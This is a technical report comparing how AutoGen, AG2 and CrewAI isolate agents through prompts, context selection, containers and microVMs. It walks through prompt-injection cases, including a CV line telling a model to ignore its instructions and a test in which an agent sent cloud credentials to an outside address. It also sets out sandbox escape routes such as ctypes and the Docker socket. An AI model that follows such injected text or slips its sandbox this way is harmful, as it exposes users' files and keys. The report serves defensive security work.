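# How open agent frameworks isolate agents: prompts, containers and virtual machines

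## What separates one agent from another

An agent here is a large language model that a program runs in a loop to carry out a task, giving it instructions and tools and feeding the results back. Agents use these tools to search the web, edit files and, very often, write and run code. An agent framework is a software library for building such programs. Many frameworks let several agents work on one job, such as one that writes code and another that reviews it. Isolation is any mechanism that keeps one agent from reading or altering what belongs to another, or keeps the code agents write away from the host, the machine and process in which the framework runs.

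This report looks closely at four open frameworks because they are popular. *Understanding Multi-Agent LLM Frameworks* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026) lists their stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, in figures published in February 2026: 50,000 for AutoGen, 38,400 for CrewAI, 18,900 for LangGraph and 14,900 for the OpenAI Agents SDK. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure attention better than use, and n8n, a general workflow tool, has 140,000 in the same table. The report also covers Microsoft Agent Framework, smolagents and OpenHands, which are not in that table, because each puts the sandbox in a different place.

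### One call, then a second agent

Suppose a user wants an agent to repair a failing test in a project. The program first assembles a context, the text that the model receives on one call. Here it contains the developer's instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model returns a tool call, which is a text request to run the tests. The model cannot run anything itself, so the program runs the test command with its own permissions, appends the output to the context and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a reply for the user instead of another tool call. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and treats it as common to all AI agents.

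An agent's context grows with every step. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in one turn and so exhaust the context window, the maximum number of tokens (word fragments) a model can handle in one call, input and output together. Agent programs therefore need code that manages what goes into the context. Developers can also use this code to keep one agent's information from another.

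Adding a second agent, such as a reviewer, can take as little as a second set of instructions and a second loop. Orogat and colleagues define an agent by six components: a role, objectives, planning mechanisms, storage, tools and a reasoning function, which the language model supplies. The list doesn't include a process, a user account or a network connection, so two agents can differ in all six components and still run as the same user on the same machine.

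What they share depends on the program around them:

- **Context**, if the program sends both agents the same message history.
- **Memory**, if notes that one agent saves turn up in the other's later calls.
- **Tools**, if both can call the same file-writing function.
- **Process**, if both loops run in one Python program. Code running inside that program can then read the variables that hold either agent's messages.
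- **Files**, if both use one workspace, the directory in which agents read and write project files.
- **Network**, if code from both can reach the same addresses.
- **Credentials**, if both can use the same password or API key.

Some of this sharing is deliberate, since a reviewer needs access to the code. The problems come from unintended sharing.

### Instructions, program logic and enforced limits

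Prompt isolation separates agents only by their instructions. For example, a reviewer agent's role description might be "comment on the code, never change it", while the program gives the reviewer and another agent the same file-writing tool. If the reviewer's model outputs a call to that tool, the program writes the file.

With context isolation, program code selects which messages and data enter each agent's context. Suppose one agent has read a configuration file containing a database password. The program passes only the changed lines of code to the reviewing agent, so the password never enters the reviewer's context and no prompt can make the reviewer reveal it. This protection fails if the reviewer has a tool that can open the configuration file.

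Execution isolation uses controls outside the model to limit what the agents' code can read, write or contact. The reviewer's tests might run in a sandbox with no network connection and a read-only copy of the project. A test that tries to upload the project would then fail, regardless of why the model wrote it.

Context isolation also depends on execution isolation. If the framework runs generated code in its own process, that code can access the other agent's messages in memory, however carefully the framework selects which messages each agent receives.

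### Why an instruction is not a boundary

Prompt injection is text in a message, file or web page that a model follows as if its user had written it. David C gives a standard example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter's system instructs a model to score CVs, and one candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

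Database software once had a similar flaw, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a command. Developers can fix the underlying cause because a database engine can handle commands and data through separate channels. A language model has no such separation and predicts the next token from all the text so far, including both the developer's instructions and the hostile CV. An added instruction to ignore commands found in CVs may well help, but it is part of the same text, and nothing outside the model enforces it. David C argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and that designers should rely on deterministic safeguards that limit what the system can do. He also cites a rule from the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

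Training does lower the odds that an attack succeeds. *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic's engineering account of its own agents, reports that on one benchmark attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on single attempts and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. Training is useful but not a reliable barrier, because an attacker can usually try again. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at the company persuaded an employee to paste in a prompt that looked like routine setup work but included a step to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Every run used the same prompt, so the result doesn't estimate how often attacks succeed in general. It does show a limit of defences in the model, which had nothing anomalous to detect because the instruction came from the user. Blocking outgoing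 traffic would have stopped the theft.

A second agent gives attackers another route to the main agent. Anthropic notes that a subagent can protect the main agent by reading untrusted pages and returning only structured facts. But if the main agent trusts the subagent's output more than a raw web page, it will also give more trust to any hostile sentence the subagent passes along.

### What the code shares with the host

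An in-process interpreter is a restricted Python evaluator that runs inside the framework's own process. It steps through the generated code and permits only certain operations, perhaps arithmetic but not file access. Because the code shares the host's process and memory, only the interpreter's checks prevent it from reaching everything the framework can open. *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, a scoring guide for sandboxes, points out that a memory-safety bug in the interpreter therefore exposes the host.

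A container is a group of processes with its own view of files and the network. It shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every file and network operation. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) checked which kernel was visible inside five sandbox products. In Daytona, which uses ordinary containers, the kernel version string matched the host's exactly. So if an ordinary program can trigger a kernel bug, code in the container can too, unless the host has the patch.

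A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own memory and kernel, which hardware virtualization separates from the host. It still shares the physical machine and the program that manages the virtual machine. In the same tests, E2B, which uses a microVM system called Firecracker, had its own kernel. Under a heavy workload, the Firecracker process made 13 distinct kinds of request to the host's kernel, compared with 62 for Daytona's container. The overhead can be small. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* gives Firecracker's start-up time as under 125 milliseconds and its memory overhead as under 5 MiB.

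The label alone does not settle how exposed a product is. Andronchik and Lokhmakov also probed 14 kernel features that past attacks have used. Code could reach 7 of them in E2B and 11 in Daytona, but 12 in Arrakis, which is also a microVM product. (Reaching a feature does not mean that an attack on it would work.)

A hosted sandbox is a container or microVM that a developer rents from a service and reaches over a network. The generated code shares no kernel or disk with the developer's machine, but it has any files and keys the framework sends. The developer also depends on the provider to separate customers from one another. The five-product comparison did not test how well providers do this, because its authors ran the products on their own server and excluded attacks between customers. They also describe the Firecracker version behind E2B's cloud service as opaque.

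Whichever of these technologies is used, access to files, the network and credentials needs separate controls. If an agent in a microVM has an open network connection and can read an API key, the microVM protects the host's kernel but little else. A developer can mount a single directory into a container as read-only and disable the container's network access. For services the agent does need, Anthropic recommends a proxy outside the sandbox that adds the API key to outgoing requests, so the agent can use the service without holding the key.

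### Where separation first fails

In their July 2026 survey, *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues sort attacks and defences by five boundaries. They argue that system structure, not prompts alone, should enforce each one.

| Boundary | When it holds | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| User-agent | User text remains a request or data, with less authority than the developer's instructions | User text takes control of the agent's behaviour |
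| Agent-tool | Tools extend what the agent can do without steering its decisions | The model treats a tool's description or output as an instruction |
| Agent-execution | The system can check, delay or block a decision before it has effects | The program runs model output without such a check |
| Agent-agent | One agent's message is a bounded contribution | Other agents trust the message by default |
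| System-environment | Web pages, documents and stored memories remain observations | Outside content enters the context and acquires authority |

The survey gives each interface *i* a contract, Γᵢ = (Tᵢ, Aᵢ, Cᵢ, Sᵢ), which sets out the trust, authority, capability and state that may pass across it. A transfer across the interface violates isolation only if it exceeds that contract. The survey treats the earliest violation in a chain of events as the primary one and later violations as its spread.

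Suppose the first agent summarises a poisoned web page, and the reviewer trusts the summary and runs a command from it that uploads a password. The failure begins at the system-environment boundary, then spreads to the agent-agent and agent-execution boundaries. A container without network access would stop the upload, but both agents would still be working from hostile text. Jing and colleagues concede that assigning a failure to one boundary takes judgement. They also find that research on agent-agent isolation and on checks before execution is less systematic than research on hostile users and web pages.

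### How strong a boundary is

In *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, developer George Fahmy scores a boundary's strength from 0 to 4. The examples below follow the project's longer scoring guide.

| Score | Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing enforces a limit | An ordinary process with the user's full permissions |
| 1 | Cooperative | The process can ignore or evade the limit | A proxy setting that code can skip by connecting directly |
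| 2 | Software-enforced | The process cannot evade the limit from inside, but an operator can change it from outside | A plain container |
| 3 | Kernel-enforced | The kernel applies a limit that nobody can loosen during the session | A container with a filter on requests to the kernel |
| 4 | Structural | The resource or line of attack does not exist inside the sandbox | A microVM, or a sandbox with no network device |

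*Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)* scores seven layers separately, including computation, files, network and credentials. E2B gets 4 for computation but 1 for credentials, because secrets are stored in environment variables that the agent can read. The taxonomy doesn't score role prompts because it treats system prompts as a matter of alignment, which concerns what an agent chooses to do.

The scale is useful shorthand, but it is not an audit. Fahmy marks version 1.0 as pending community review, and Product Hunt lists him as the founder of Stakpak, whose product Warden is among those he scores. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software vendor Coder, dates the taxonomy to March 2026 and notes that nearly every product's score was inferred from documentation. It also puts namespaces, the kernel feature behind containers, at level 3, while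 the project's own guide puts namespaces without a filter at level 2. An agent described as running in a container could be at either level, because not all containers have a filter. Docker's default filter blocks about 44 kinds of request to the kernel, according to Anthropic, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no filter on the Daytona container they tested.

### Four questions for every framework

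1. What does each agent see? This covers the messages, memory and files that reach its context, and whether a prompt or program code does the selecting.
2. Where does its code run? The answer may be the framework's own process, a container, a microVM or a rented machine.
3. What is the default? A strong sandbox that a developer has to switch on protects only the developers who do so.
4. What happens when the boundary is unavailable, for instance because Docker is not running? A framework fails closed if it refuses to run the code, and fails open if it runs the code with weaker protection.

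Failing closed can leave users without a working agent, a problem Anthropic had with Cowork, its desktop agent for general office work. The first version ran both the agent loop and the generated code inside a virtual machine, so any failure at start-up made the product unusable. Anthropic then moved the loop onto the host and left code execution in the virtual machine. The agent can now reply and help with the fault when the virtual machine crashes, and the code it writes still runs only in the virtual machine. A framework that fails open would run that code on the host, and a user who saw the task finish might never learn that the sandbox was missing.

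## AutoGen: a shared conversation and an optional Docker container

AutoGen, which began at Microsoft Research, is a library in which agents solve a task by talking to one another. In its group chats, every agent receives the others' replies. The code that agents write can run in a Docker container or directly on the host. Microsoft rebuilt the library for version 0.4 in January 2025. According to Microsoft's *AutoGen v0.4*, agents in this version communicate through asynchronous messages, so a sender can continue without waiting for a reply.

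### How a message reaches the group

A group chat consists of participants and a manager, which picks who speaks next. In a RoundRobinGroupChat the participants take turns in a fixed order, while in a SelectorGroupChat a model chooses the next speaker. In Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_agentchat.teams._group_chat._base_group_chat*, every participant subscribes to two topics, or named message channels: its own and the group's. A message then travels as follows:

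1. The program turns the user's task into a message and sends it to the manager, which relays it to every participant.
2. The manager picks a speaker and sends a request to that participant's own topic.
3. A wrapper around the participant hands the agent all the group messages that have arrived since its last turn.
4. The agent calls its model, and perhaps some tools, and returns a reply.
5. The wrapper publishes the reply to the group topic, where every other participant's wrapper stores it for later.

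An agent in a group chat shares only its reply, so its intermediate steps, such as tool calls, stay out of the other agents' contexts. Tool output often reaches the group anyway, because AutoGen's standard AssistantAgent by default returns a tool's result as its reply. If the agent has just read a configuration file containing a database password, everyone in the chat receives the password.

AutoGen lets a whole team be a participant in a larger group chat. It publishes the chat messages in the inner team's result to the outer group, so putting some of the agents into a smaller team doesn't hide their discussion.

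AutoGen keeps unrelated teams separate. Each team gets a random ID, which AutoGen adds to the names of the team's topics so that a message for one team can't reach another by accident. Microsoft's *autogen-agentchat* records that Microsoft made this change when it let developers choose the runtime for their teams. (A runtime is the component that creates agents and delivers their messages.) But the IDs don't control access. Any code that holds the runtime object can subscribe to a topic if it knows the name.

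### What each agent keeps for itself

Each AssistantAgent has its own tools and its own system message, which contains its standing instructions. A reviewer agent without a file-writing tool therefore can't write files through AutoGen, even if another agent asks it to. Each agent also has its own model context, AutoGen's name for the message history sent to the model, although in a group chat the agents' histories contain much the same messages.

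Developers can avoid the shared conversation by making one agent a tool of another. In an example from the README for Microsoft's *AutoGen*, a general assistant can call a maths expert and a chemistry expert. Each expert receives only the assistant's question and returns only its last message. This context isolation keeps the experts from seeing each other's work. Later releases also include MessageFilterAgent, a wrapper that can drop messages from chosen senders before they reach an agent's model.

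Unless the developer supplies another runtime, a team creates a SingleThreadedAgentRuntime, which delivers messages inside a single Python process. The agents' instructions, histories and keys therefore share that process's memory.

AutoGen also has a distributed runtime, which can connect agents in different processes and supports Python and .NET. But passing this runtime to a group chat doesn't put the agents in separate processes, because the chat takes participants that already exist as Python objects in one program and registers them all with one runtime from there. To separate the agents, a developer would have to use AutoGen's lower-level Core interface and start a process for each. Even then, processes under the same user account can usually open the same files.

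### Does AutoGen lack memory boundaries?

*Situating AI Agents in their World* (Bentley, Lim and Ishikawa, 2025) states that AutoGen "does not have native isolation or memory boundaries" and that its behaviour is entirely prompt-based. This is close to right for the group chat. Its constructor has no parameter for who may read what, so a developer who wants one member to keep a secret from the rest has little to rely on except instructions. But the claim is too strong for the library as a whole, because AutoGen gives agents separate tools and histories and can pass just one message between them.

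Their experiment used AutoGen 0.5.3 with GPT-4o and a fictional report about a pandemic that kills everyone it infects. Five agents each rewrote the report for a different audience, following a written policy. The policy for the public version prohibited mortality rates unless someone had expressly marked them for public disclosure. The researchers then tried three prompts on the public agent, repeating the experiment 30 times, and counted how often it kept the mortality rate secret:

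| What the prompt did | Secret kept |
|---|---|
| Told the agent to give the rate to medical personnel | 63% |
| Claimed that the information was now declassified | 37% |
| Claimed that the rate was now marked for public disclosure | 17% |

The researchers' own system never leaked the figure, because the agent that answered the questions worked only from the public version of the report, which didn't contain it.

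So the experiment is better evidence for the value of context isolation than for a flaw specific to AutoGen. The AutoGen agent had the secret in its context, with only a written policy to protect it. The most successful prompt contained the claim that the policy's own exception applied, and the agent could not check whether anyone had marked the rate for disclosure. A developer could build the safer arrangement in AutoGen by having one agent write the public version and giving only that text to a second agent outside the group chat. Bentley and colleagues do not claim that AutoGen is inherently insecure, and they think it could support their design with extra code for access control. A newer model might also resist these prompts more often than GPT-4o did.

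### From a message to running code

In a group chat, a participant called CodeExecutorAgent usually runs the code, and it doesn't need a model to do so. In an older build of Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_agentchat.agents._code_executor_agent*, it searches the text messages it receives for code blocks and runs every one, regardless of the sender. If a web-browsing agent copies a code block from a hostile page into the chat, CodeExecutorAgent could therefore run it. Newer versions still run code without approval unless the developer supplies an approval function, which can show each block to a person first.

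CodeExecutorAgent passes the blocks to an executor, an object that runs them somewhere and returns the output. The one that Microsoft recommends is DockerCommandLineCodeExecutor. Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_ext.code_executors.docker._docker_code_executor* contains these steps:

1. At start-up, the executor connects to Docker and creates a container from python:3-slim, a small standard Python image. The container stays up between code blocks.
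2. The executor mounts a work directory from the host at /workspace inside the container, with permission to read and write. If the developer doesn't choose a directory, AutoGen creates a temporary one.
3. For each block, AutoGen saves the code as a file in the work directory. The code can specify its own filename in a comment, but AutoGen rejects names that point outside the directory.
4. The executor runs the file inside the container and stops it after 60 seconds unless the developer has set another limit.
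5. AutoGen returns the output to the chat. If a block fails, it skips the blocks that follow, and the agent that wrote the code can read the error and try again.

The time limit applies to the command that runs one code block. A background process started by that code can keep running past the limit because the container is still up.

The temporary directory is a fairly recent default. In March 2025, the executors still used the current directory, which is often the developer's project folder, so generated files would end up among the source code. AutoGen maintainer Eric Zhu (ekzhu, 2025) requested the change that month in *Code Executor should by default use a temp directory for working directory*. AutoGen now warns developers who choose the current directory.

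The choice of directory matters because a mount gives the container access to real files on the host. If code in the container deletes a file in /workspace, the file disappears from the host too. This hardly matters for a temporary directory, which AutoGen removes when the executor stops, but in a project folder the generated code can change anything in the project. Developers can add further mounts. Microsoft's example, meant only to show the syntax, mounts a user's home directory with write access, and a developer who copied it would lose much of the container's protection for files.

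### What AutoGen leaves to Docker's defaults

The call that creates the container specifies the image, the mounts and a few options, such as access to graphics processors. It doesn't set a network mode, a user or a memory limit. Nor does it drop any capabilities, the separate permissions into which Linux divides an administrator's powers. Docker's defaults therefore apply:

- **Network.** Docker connects the container to its standard bridge network. Code can normally reach the internet from there, and often other machines on the local network as well.
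- **User and capabilities.** The code runs as the image's default user, which for python:3-slim is root. Docker withholds many capabilities from root in a container, so this isn't the same as root on the host, but an attacker who finds a kernel bug starts with more permissions than necessary.
- **Memory.** Docker sets no limit, so a runaway program can use up the host's memory.
- **Kernel requests.** AutoGen doesn't disable Docker's standard filter, so it remains in place where the Docker installation supports it.

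An open network is useful because generated programs often need to download libraries or data. The executor also runs pip, Python's package installer, in the container when a developer supplies helper functions that require extra packages. But an open network also lets a program send out anything it can read in /workspace, and any secret from the conversation that an agent has written into the code.

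The executor's constructor has no parameters for the network mode, user, memory limit or capabilities. A developer can build a custom image whose default user isn't root, but would have to modify the executor or change Docker's own settings to cut off the network.

Credentials are better protected. Docker doesn't copy the host's environment variables into a container by default, and AutoGen adds none when it creates the container. Microsoft tells developers to store their OpenAI API key in an environment variable, so the key stays outside the container unless the developer puts it there some other way.

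The alternative, LocalCommandLineCodeExecutor, has no comparable protection. It runs each block in a separate process on the host, which keeps ordinary code out of the framework's memory. But the process has the user's permissions, so it can open the user's other files and connect to any address the user can. A new process also normally inherits its parent's environment variables, which here would include the API key. Microsoft's *autogen_ext.code_executors.local* puts a danger notice on this executor and describes a check that compares shell commands with a list of dangerous ones. Such a check might catch an accidental command to wipe a disk, but it wouldn't stop a Python script from deleting the same files without using a listed command.

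### Agents that share an executor

An AutoGen container belongs to an executor, and several agents can use the same executor. Suppose a developer creates one Docker executor and passes it to two CodeExecutorAgents, one for each of two programmers. Both agents run their code in the same container, with the same /workspace directory and installed packages. If both save a file called main.py, the second overwrites the first. Either could also read the other's results or replace a library that the other depends on. Python variables don't carry over between code blocks, because each block starts a new process.

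Separate executors give the agents separate containers and, by default, separate temporary directories. But the containers share Docker's default network and can normally connect to each other by address. If a developer gives two executors the same container name, the one that starts later forcibly removes the other's container. AutoGen avoids this by generating a random name when the developer doesn't supply one.

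### What happens when Docker is missing

If a developer explicitly creates a Docker executor and Docker isn't running, the executor fails closed, raising an error at start-up without running any code.

AutoGen also has a helper function, create_default_code_executor, which fails open. Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_ext.code_executors* shows that the function checks whether Docker responds. If it does, the function returns a Docker executor; otherwise it issues a warning and returns the local executor. The rest of the program works the same way with either, and the warning is easy to miss on a server, where nobody may be watching the console.

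The fallback can happen even while Docker is running. AutoGen contacts Docker through an optional Python package. Without that package, the function returns the local executor and still warns that Docker is unavailable. But if Docker stops just after responding to the function, the program already has a Docker executor, which raises an error at start-up.

Most ready-made teams don't need a default executor, because the developer builds the participants and chooses their executor. MagenticOne, a complete team for web and file tasks, appears to be the only one with a default. Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_ext.teams.magentic_one* has a private copy of the helper function, which runs whenever the developer doesn't supply an executor. Microsoft has deprecated creating the team without one, so the developer also gets a deprecation warning, but the code still runs.

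In February 2025 MagenticOne always used the local executor. *autogen-ext* (2025) reports that the developer who changed this presumed the setting came from AutoGen's benchmarking program. Local execution was reasonable there because the benchmark already ran inside Docker, but on a user's own computer the same setting ran code outside any container. The change moved MagenticOne's command-line program to Docker but left the team itself on the local executor for compatibility. Microsoft switched the general default to Docker in September 2025, and *AutoGen AgentChat* (2025) lists this change shortly before version 0.7.5.

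AutoGen's older 0.2 series was stricter. Its use_docker setting determined whether code ran in a container or on the host. From version 0.2.8, in January 2024, the setting defaulted to Docker, and AutoGen raised an error if Docker wasn't running. Developers had to turn the setting off to run code on the host. With MagenticOne's current default, the program gives a warning and continues if Docker isn't running.

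### The parts of MagenticOne outside the container

Even with Docker enabled, only part of MagenticOne runs in the container. One agent writes code, and a terminal runs it there using the executor. MagenticOne gives the executor only to the terminal, so FileSurfer, which reads local files, and WebSurfer, which controls a browser, run on the host.

An attack could therefore get around the container's limits on files. Suppose a web page contains a prompt injection that tells the agents to look for a password. WebSurfer reports the text to the group, and FileSurfer opens a local file and reports the password. The coding agent then writes a program that sends the password to an outside address over the container's open network. The program doesn't need access to the host's disk because the password reached it through the conversation. The attack would work only if each agent's model followed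 the injected instructions, which is far from certain, but Microsoft warns that MagenticOne may be susceptible to prompt injection from web pages.

Microsoft recommends running all tasks in containers, restricting the agents' internet access and keeping sensitive data away from them. Putting the whole program in a container would also enclose the browser and the file reader. The Docker executor supports this with a setting for containers that start other containers. But the program inside would need access to Docker, which developers often provide by sharing the host's Docker socket, the connection programs use to control Docker. An attacker who took over the program could then use the socket to start a new container with the host's files mounted, so the outer container would offer little protection.

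### AG2, the fork with stricter containers

AG2 is a separate continuation of AutoGen. Chi Wang and Qingyun Wu administer it, and Wu was the first author of the original AutoGen paper. According to *ag2 1.3.4* (Wang and Wu, 2026), the project split in two with version 1.0 in July 2026. AG2 Classic keeps the old AutoGen interface, while AG2 is a new framework that can't run the old code unchanged.

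AG2's *GroupChat* says that all agents in a Classic group chat "share the same context". Classic can run code on the host, in Docker or in several hosted services. According to the Classic edition of AG2's *Code Execution*, the Docker executor also forwards extra options to Docker when it creates the container, so a developer can disable the network or set a memory limit. Microsoft's version doesn't allow this.

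The new framework replaces the group chat with a hub and channels. Some channels connect two agents, and one type closes after a single question and answer. Others connect a larger group that takes turns. A developer can keep a discussion between a planner and a reviewer away from the other agents without writing any instructions about secrecy. The hub still logs the messages, and in the project's example the hub and the agents run in the same Python program.

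AG2 has also changed what its Docker containers allow. The current edition of AG2's *Code Execution* lists the network and memory limits below as safety defaults, and a beta edition adds the user setting.

| Setting | AutoGen's Docker executor | AG2's Docker environment |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Docker's default, normally open | Disabled unless the developer enables it |
| Memory | No limit | 512 MB |
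| User | The image's default user | The image's default user |

The network setting is easy to misread in code. AG2's *DockerPythonEnvironment* describes a Docker environment from 2025 whose network option also defaults to None. Without quotation marks, None in Python means that the developer hasn't chosen a network, so Docker uses its open default. The new environment instead passes the text "none", which disables the network.

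According to its beta documentation, AG2's tool for running code has no default environment, so the developer must choose Docker, a hosted sandbox or an environment of their own. AG2 calls the hosted service Daytona the strongest of these, but that depends on the threat. Daytona keeps generated code off the developer's machine, but the copy that Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested used an ordinary container. AG2 also warns that two agents using the same tool instance share its files, and recommends a separate environment for each agent or conversation.

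AG2's shell tool, which runs terminal commands, doesn't follow the stricter approach. If a developer supplies no environment, the tool runs commands on the host in a temporary directory, according to AG2's *Local Shell*. Commands start in that directory, but an ordinary command can still open a file elsewhere on the disk.

### Maintenance

In Microsoft's *AutoGen Update*, Eric Zhu announced that AutoGen and another Microsoft library, Semantic Kernel, were merging into Microsoft Agent Framework. He promised critical bug fixes and security patches for AutoGen, but no significant new features. AutoGen's README now describes it as community-managed, warns that responses may be limited and directs new users to Microsoft Agent Framework.

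Microsoft has continued to fix AutoGen, merging two security changes in March 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). One strengthened a network connection in AutoGen Studio, the project's graphical interface. The other made AutoGen load the Python code specified in saved configurations only from trusted sources. But the latest version in the release list of Microsoft's *AutoGen agents and teams library* (2025) is 0.7.5, from 30 September 2025. If that list is complete, developers who install AutoGen in the usual way get neither fix and would have to install it from the source repository to have them.

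## CrewAI: role prompts, and a code sandbox withdrawn in 2026

João Moura created CrewAI, an open-source Python framework in which a team of agents, called a crew, works through a list of tasks. *What is crewAI?* (Winland, Syed and Gutowska) compares a crew to colleagues who delegate work and ask each other questions. Until April 2026, CrewAI had its own tool for running the code that agents write. The company removed it after a security researcher found that it could run code with much weaker protection than a container provides. CrewAI now directs developers to hosted sandboxes.

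### How a role becomes a prompt

A developer describes each agent with a role (such as "Data Analyst"), a goal (e.g. to find insights in data) and a backstory (e.g. ten years of experience). CrewAI's *Customizing Prompts* explains that the framework inserts these texts into a template for the agent's system prompt. The task's description and expected output normally follow in a separate user message.

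CrewAI also adds instructions that the developer didn't write. For instance, it tells an agent with tools to reply with a thought, then the name of one tool, then the input for that tool. CrewAI calls these hidden additions a transparency issue for production systems. Developers can print the complete prompt and replace the templates.

All of this text is prompt isolation. As in AutoGen, an agent's tool list limits it more firmly, because CrewAI runs only the tools on that list.

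### What one task passes to the next

When tasks run in sequence, CrewAI puts the output of a finished task into the prompt for the next one. A developer can instead use a task's context setting to choose which earlier outputs its prompt includes. In a crew that researches, writes and translates an article, the developer can give the translation task only the finished article, which keeps the research notes out of its prompt. This context isolation is more selective than AutoGen's group chat, but it still depends on what the writer's model puts in the article. If the model copies a password from the notes into the article, the translator gets the password too.

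Agents can also pass information to each other through delegation. According to CrewAI, an agent with the setting allow_delegation=True receives two extra tools, one for handing work to a coworker and one for asking a coworker a question. For each tool, the calling agent's model writes the request, the coworker's name and some context, so the model rather than the program code decides what information goes with the request.

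Delegation also weakens the tool lists. A reviewer agent with no file-writing tool can ask a programmer agent that has one to edit a file. The programmer's model might refuse, but CrewAI's tool lists don't block the request. A developer who relies on tool lists to limit an agent therefore needs to check which coworkers that agent can delegate to.

### What crew memory shares

Crew memory can give an agent information that the developer excluded from its task context. CrewAI explains that after each task, the crew extracts facts from the output and saves them. Before each task, the agent searches the memory for relevant facts, and CrewAI adds them to the prompt. All agents share this memory unless the developer gives an agent its own. In the example above, the translator could therefore receive a fact from the research notes, even though the developer left the notes out of the translation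 task.

It is hard to predict which facts a search of CrewAI's memory will return. CrewAI's *Memory* describes a single store that replaced several separate kinds of memory. When CrewAI saves an item, a language model infers its category, importance and scope, which is its place in a tree of memories. A search ranks items by importance, age and similarity in meaning to the query. The ranking does not take into account whether an agent should be allowed to see an item.

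Developers can restrict an agent to one branch of the memory tree. In an example from CrewAI, the researcher has the scope /agent/researcher and can see only that branch, while the writer uses the crew's shared memory. This limits what the researcher can recall but doesn't necessarily hide its findings from the writer. CrewAI notes that a search within a scope covers only that branch. A search from the root would therefore presumably include the researcher's branch. The researcher's task output can also go straight into the writer's prompt, whatever the memory settings.

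### When the program logic has bugs

A crew's agents are normally objects in one Python process, so their separation depends on CrewAI's own code working correctly. CrewAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists several fixes to that code:

- In April, CrewAI stopped pieces of streamed output from one run getting into another.
- In May, it began clearing an agent's messages between invocations of the loop that runs it.
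- Also in May, it fixed a bug that let agents with a shared model object alter each other's stop words, the strings at which a model stops writing.
- In June, it separated the internal state of crews that run at the same time.

These look like ordinary programming errors, and the changelog doesn't mention a leak of private data. But a company that runs crews for several customers in one process would rely on this code to keep the customers apart. Giving each customer a separate process, with its own user account, would limit the damage from the next such bug.

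CrewAI also lets developers write hooks, functions that it calls at set points in a run and that can block a step. A hook is a better safeguard than a sentence in a backstory if CrewAI always calls it. Version 1.15.19, released on 4 September 2026, made hooks on model calls run on every path through the program and made CrewAI block a call when a hook rejects it. In earlier versions, some model calls could evidently get past them.

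### Where CodeInterpreterTool ran code

The tool that CrewAI withdrew was called CodeInterpreterTool. A developer could add it to an agent's tool list or set allow_code_execution=True, which added it automatically. CrewAI's *Code Interpreter* describes its normal procedure with Docker:

1. The tool checked for the Docker image it needed and built one if necessary.
2. It created a container and mounted the host's current working directory inside it.
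3. It installed any libraries that the agent's model had asked for.
4. It ran the code and returned the output to the agent.
5. It stopped and removed the container.

Each call had its own container, so a background process couldn't survive into the next call, although it can in AutoGen. The mounted directory was a bigger problem. CrewAI described the container as safe whatever the code contained, but warned on the same page that code could reach sensitive files in that directory. Developers often start a program from its project folder and keep their API keys there in a .env file. CrewAI also warned that libraries chosen by an agent could contain malicious code.

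If Docker was unavailable, the tool automatically ran the code in SandboxPython, an in-process interpreter that blocked many modules and built-in functions and couldn't install libraries. AutoGen's helper function also continues with weaker protection when Docker is missing. Developers could also enable an unsafe mode in CrewAI's tool, which ran any code directly on the host.

### Why a list of blocked modules was weaker

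Python code can use modules such as os to run system commands. SandboxPython blocked imports of certain modules, but CrewAI later acknowledged that its blocklist omitted ctypes, a standard module that lets Python call functions in compiled C libraries. These include the operating system's own functions for opening files and starting programs, so code with access to ctypes could do what the blocked modules do without importing them.

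Adding ctypes to the blocklist would have closed that gap, but a blocklist permits anything its author didn't think to block. Python's standard library is large, and every installed package adds more modules. The interpreter in smolagents instead starts from a list of permitted imports. Code that escaped CrewAI's sandbox could also reach its API keys and messages, because it ran inside CrewAI's own process.

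The kernel applies the same limits to code in a container whichever module makes a request, so the container doesn't depend on recognising dangerous modules. Unless the kernel, Docker or the container's setup also had a flaw, code that used ctypes in CrewAI's container could have reached only the container's files and the mounted project directory.

### Four vulnerabilities

Yarden Porat, of the security company Cyata, found the problem with the fallback and three related vulnerabilities. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps researchers and software makers disclose security flaws, notified CrewAI on 5 January 2026. It published the details on 30 March in vulnerability note VU#221883, *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026). Each flaw has a public identifier, called a CVE number.

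| Identifier | Fault | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-2275 | The code interpreter fell back to SandboxPython when it couldn't reach Docker | Escape from the interpreter by calling C functions |
| CVE-2026-2287 | CrewAI didn't properly check that Docker was still running | The same weaker interpreter, in a program that had started with Docker |
| CVE-2026-2286 | Search tools that retrieve documents for a model didn't properly check web addresses | Content from internal and cloud services that only the server can reach |
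| CVE-2026-2285 | A tool that loads JSON data files didn't check file paths | The contents of files elsewhere on the server |

The attacker first had to influence an agent that could use the code interpreter, either by writing to the agent directly or by leaving a prompt injection in something it would read. They might then combine the flaws to run code on the host, read its files and steal credentials. In unsafe mode, the code already ran on the host without a sandbox.

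According to CERT/CC's description, both flaws in the interpreter require Docker to be unreachable when the code runs. Its impact summary is less clear, because it also lists a sandbox bypass for hosts that use Docker. That probably means hosts configured to use Docker where it later became unavailable.

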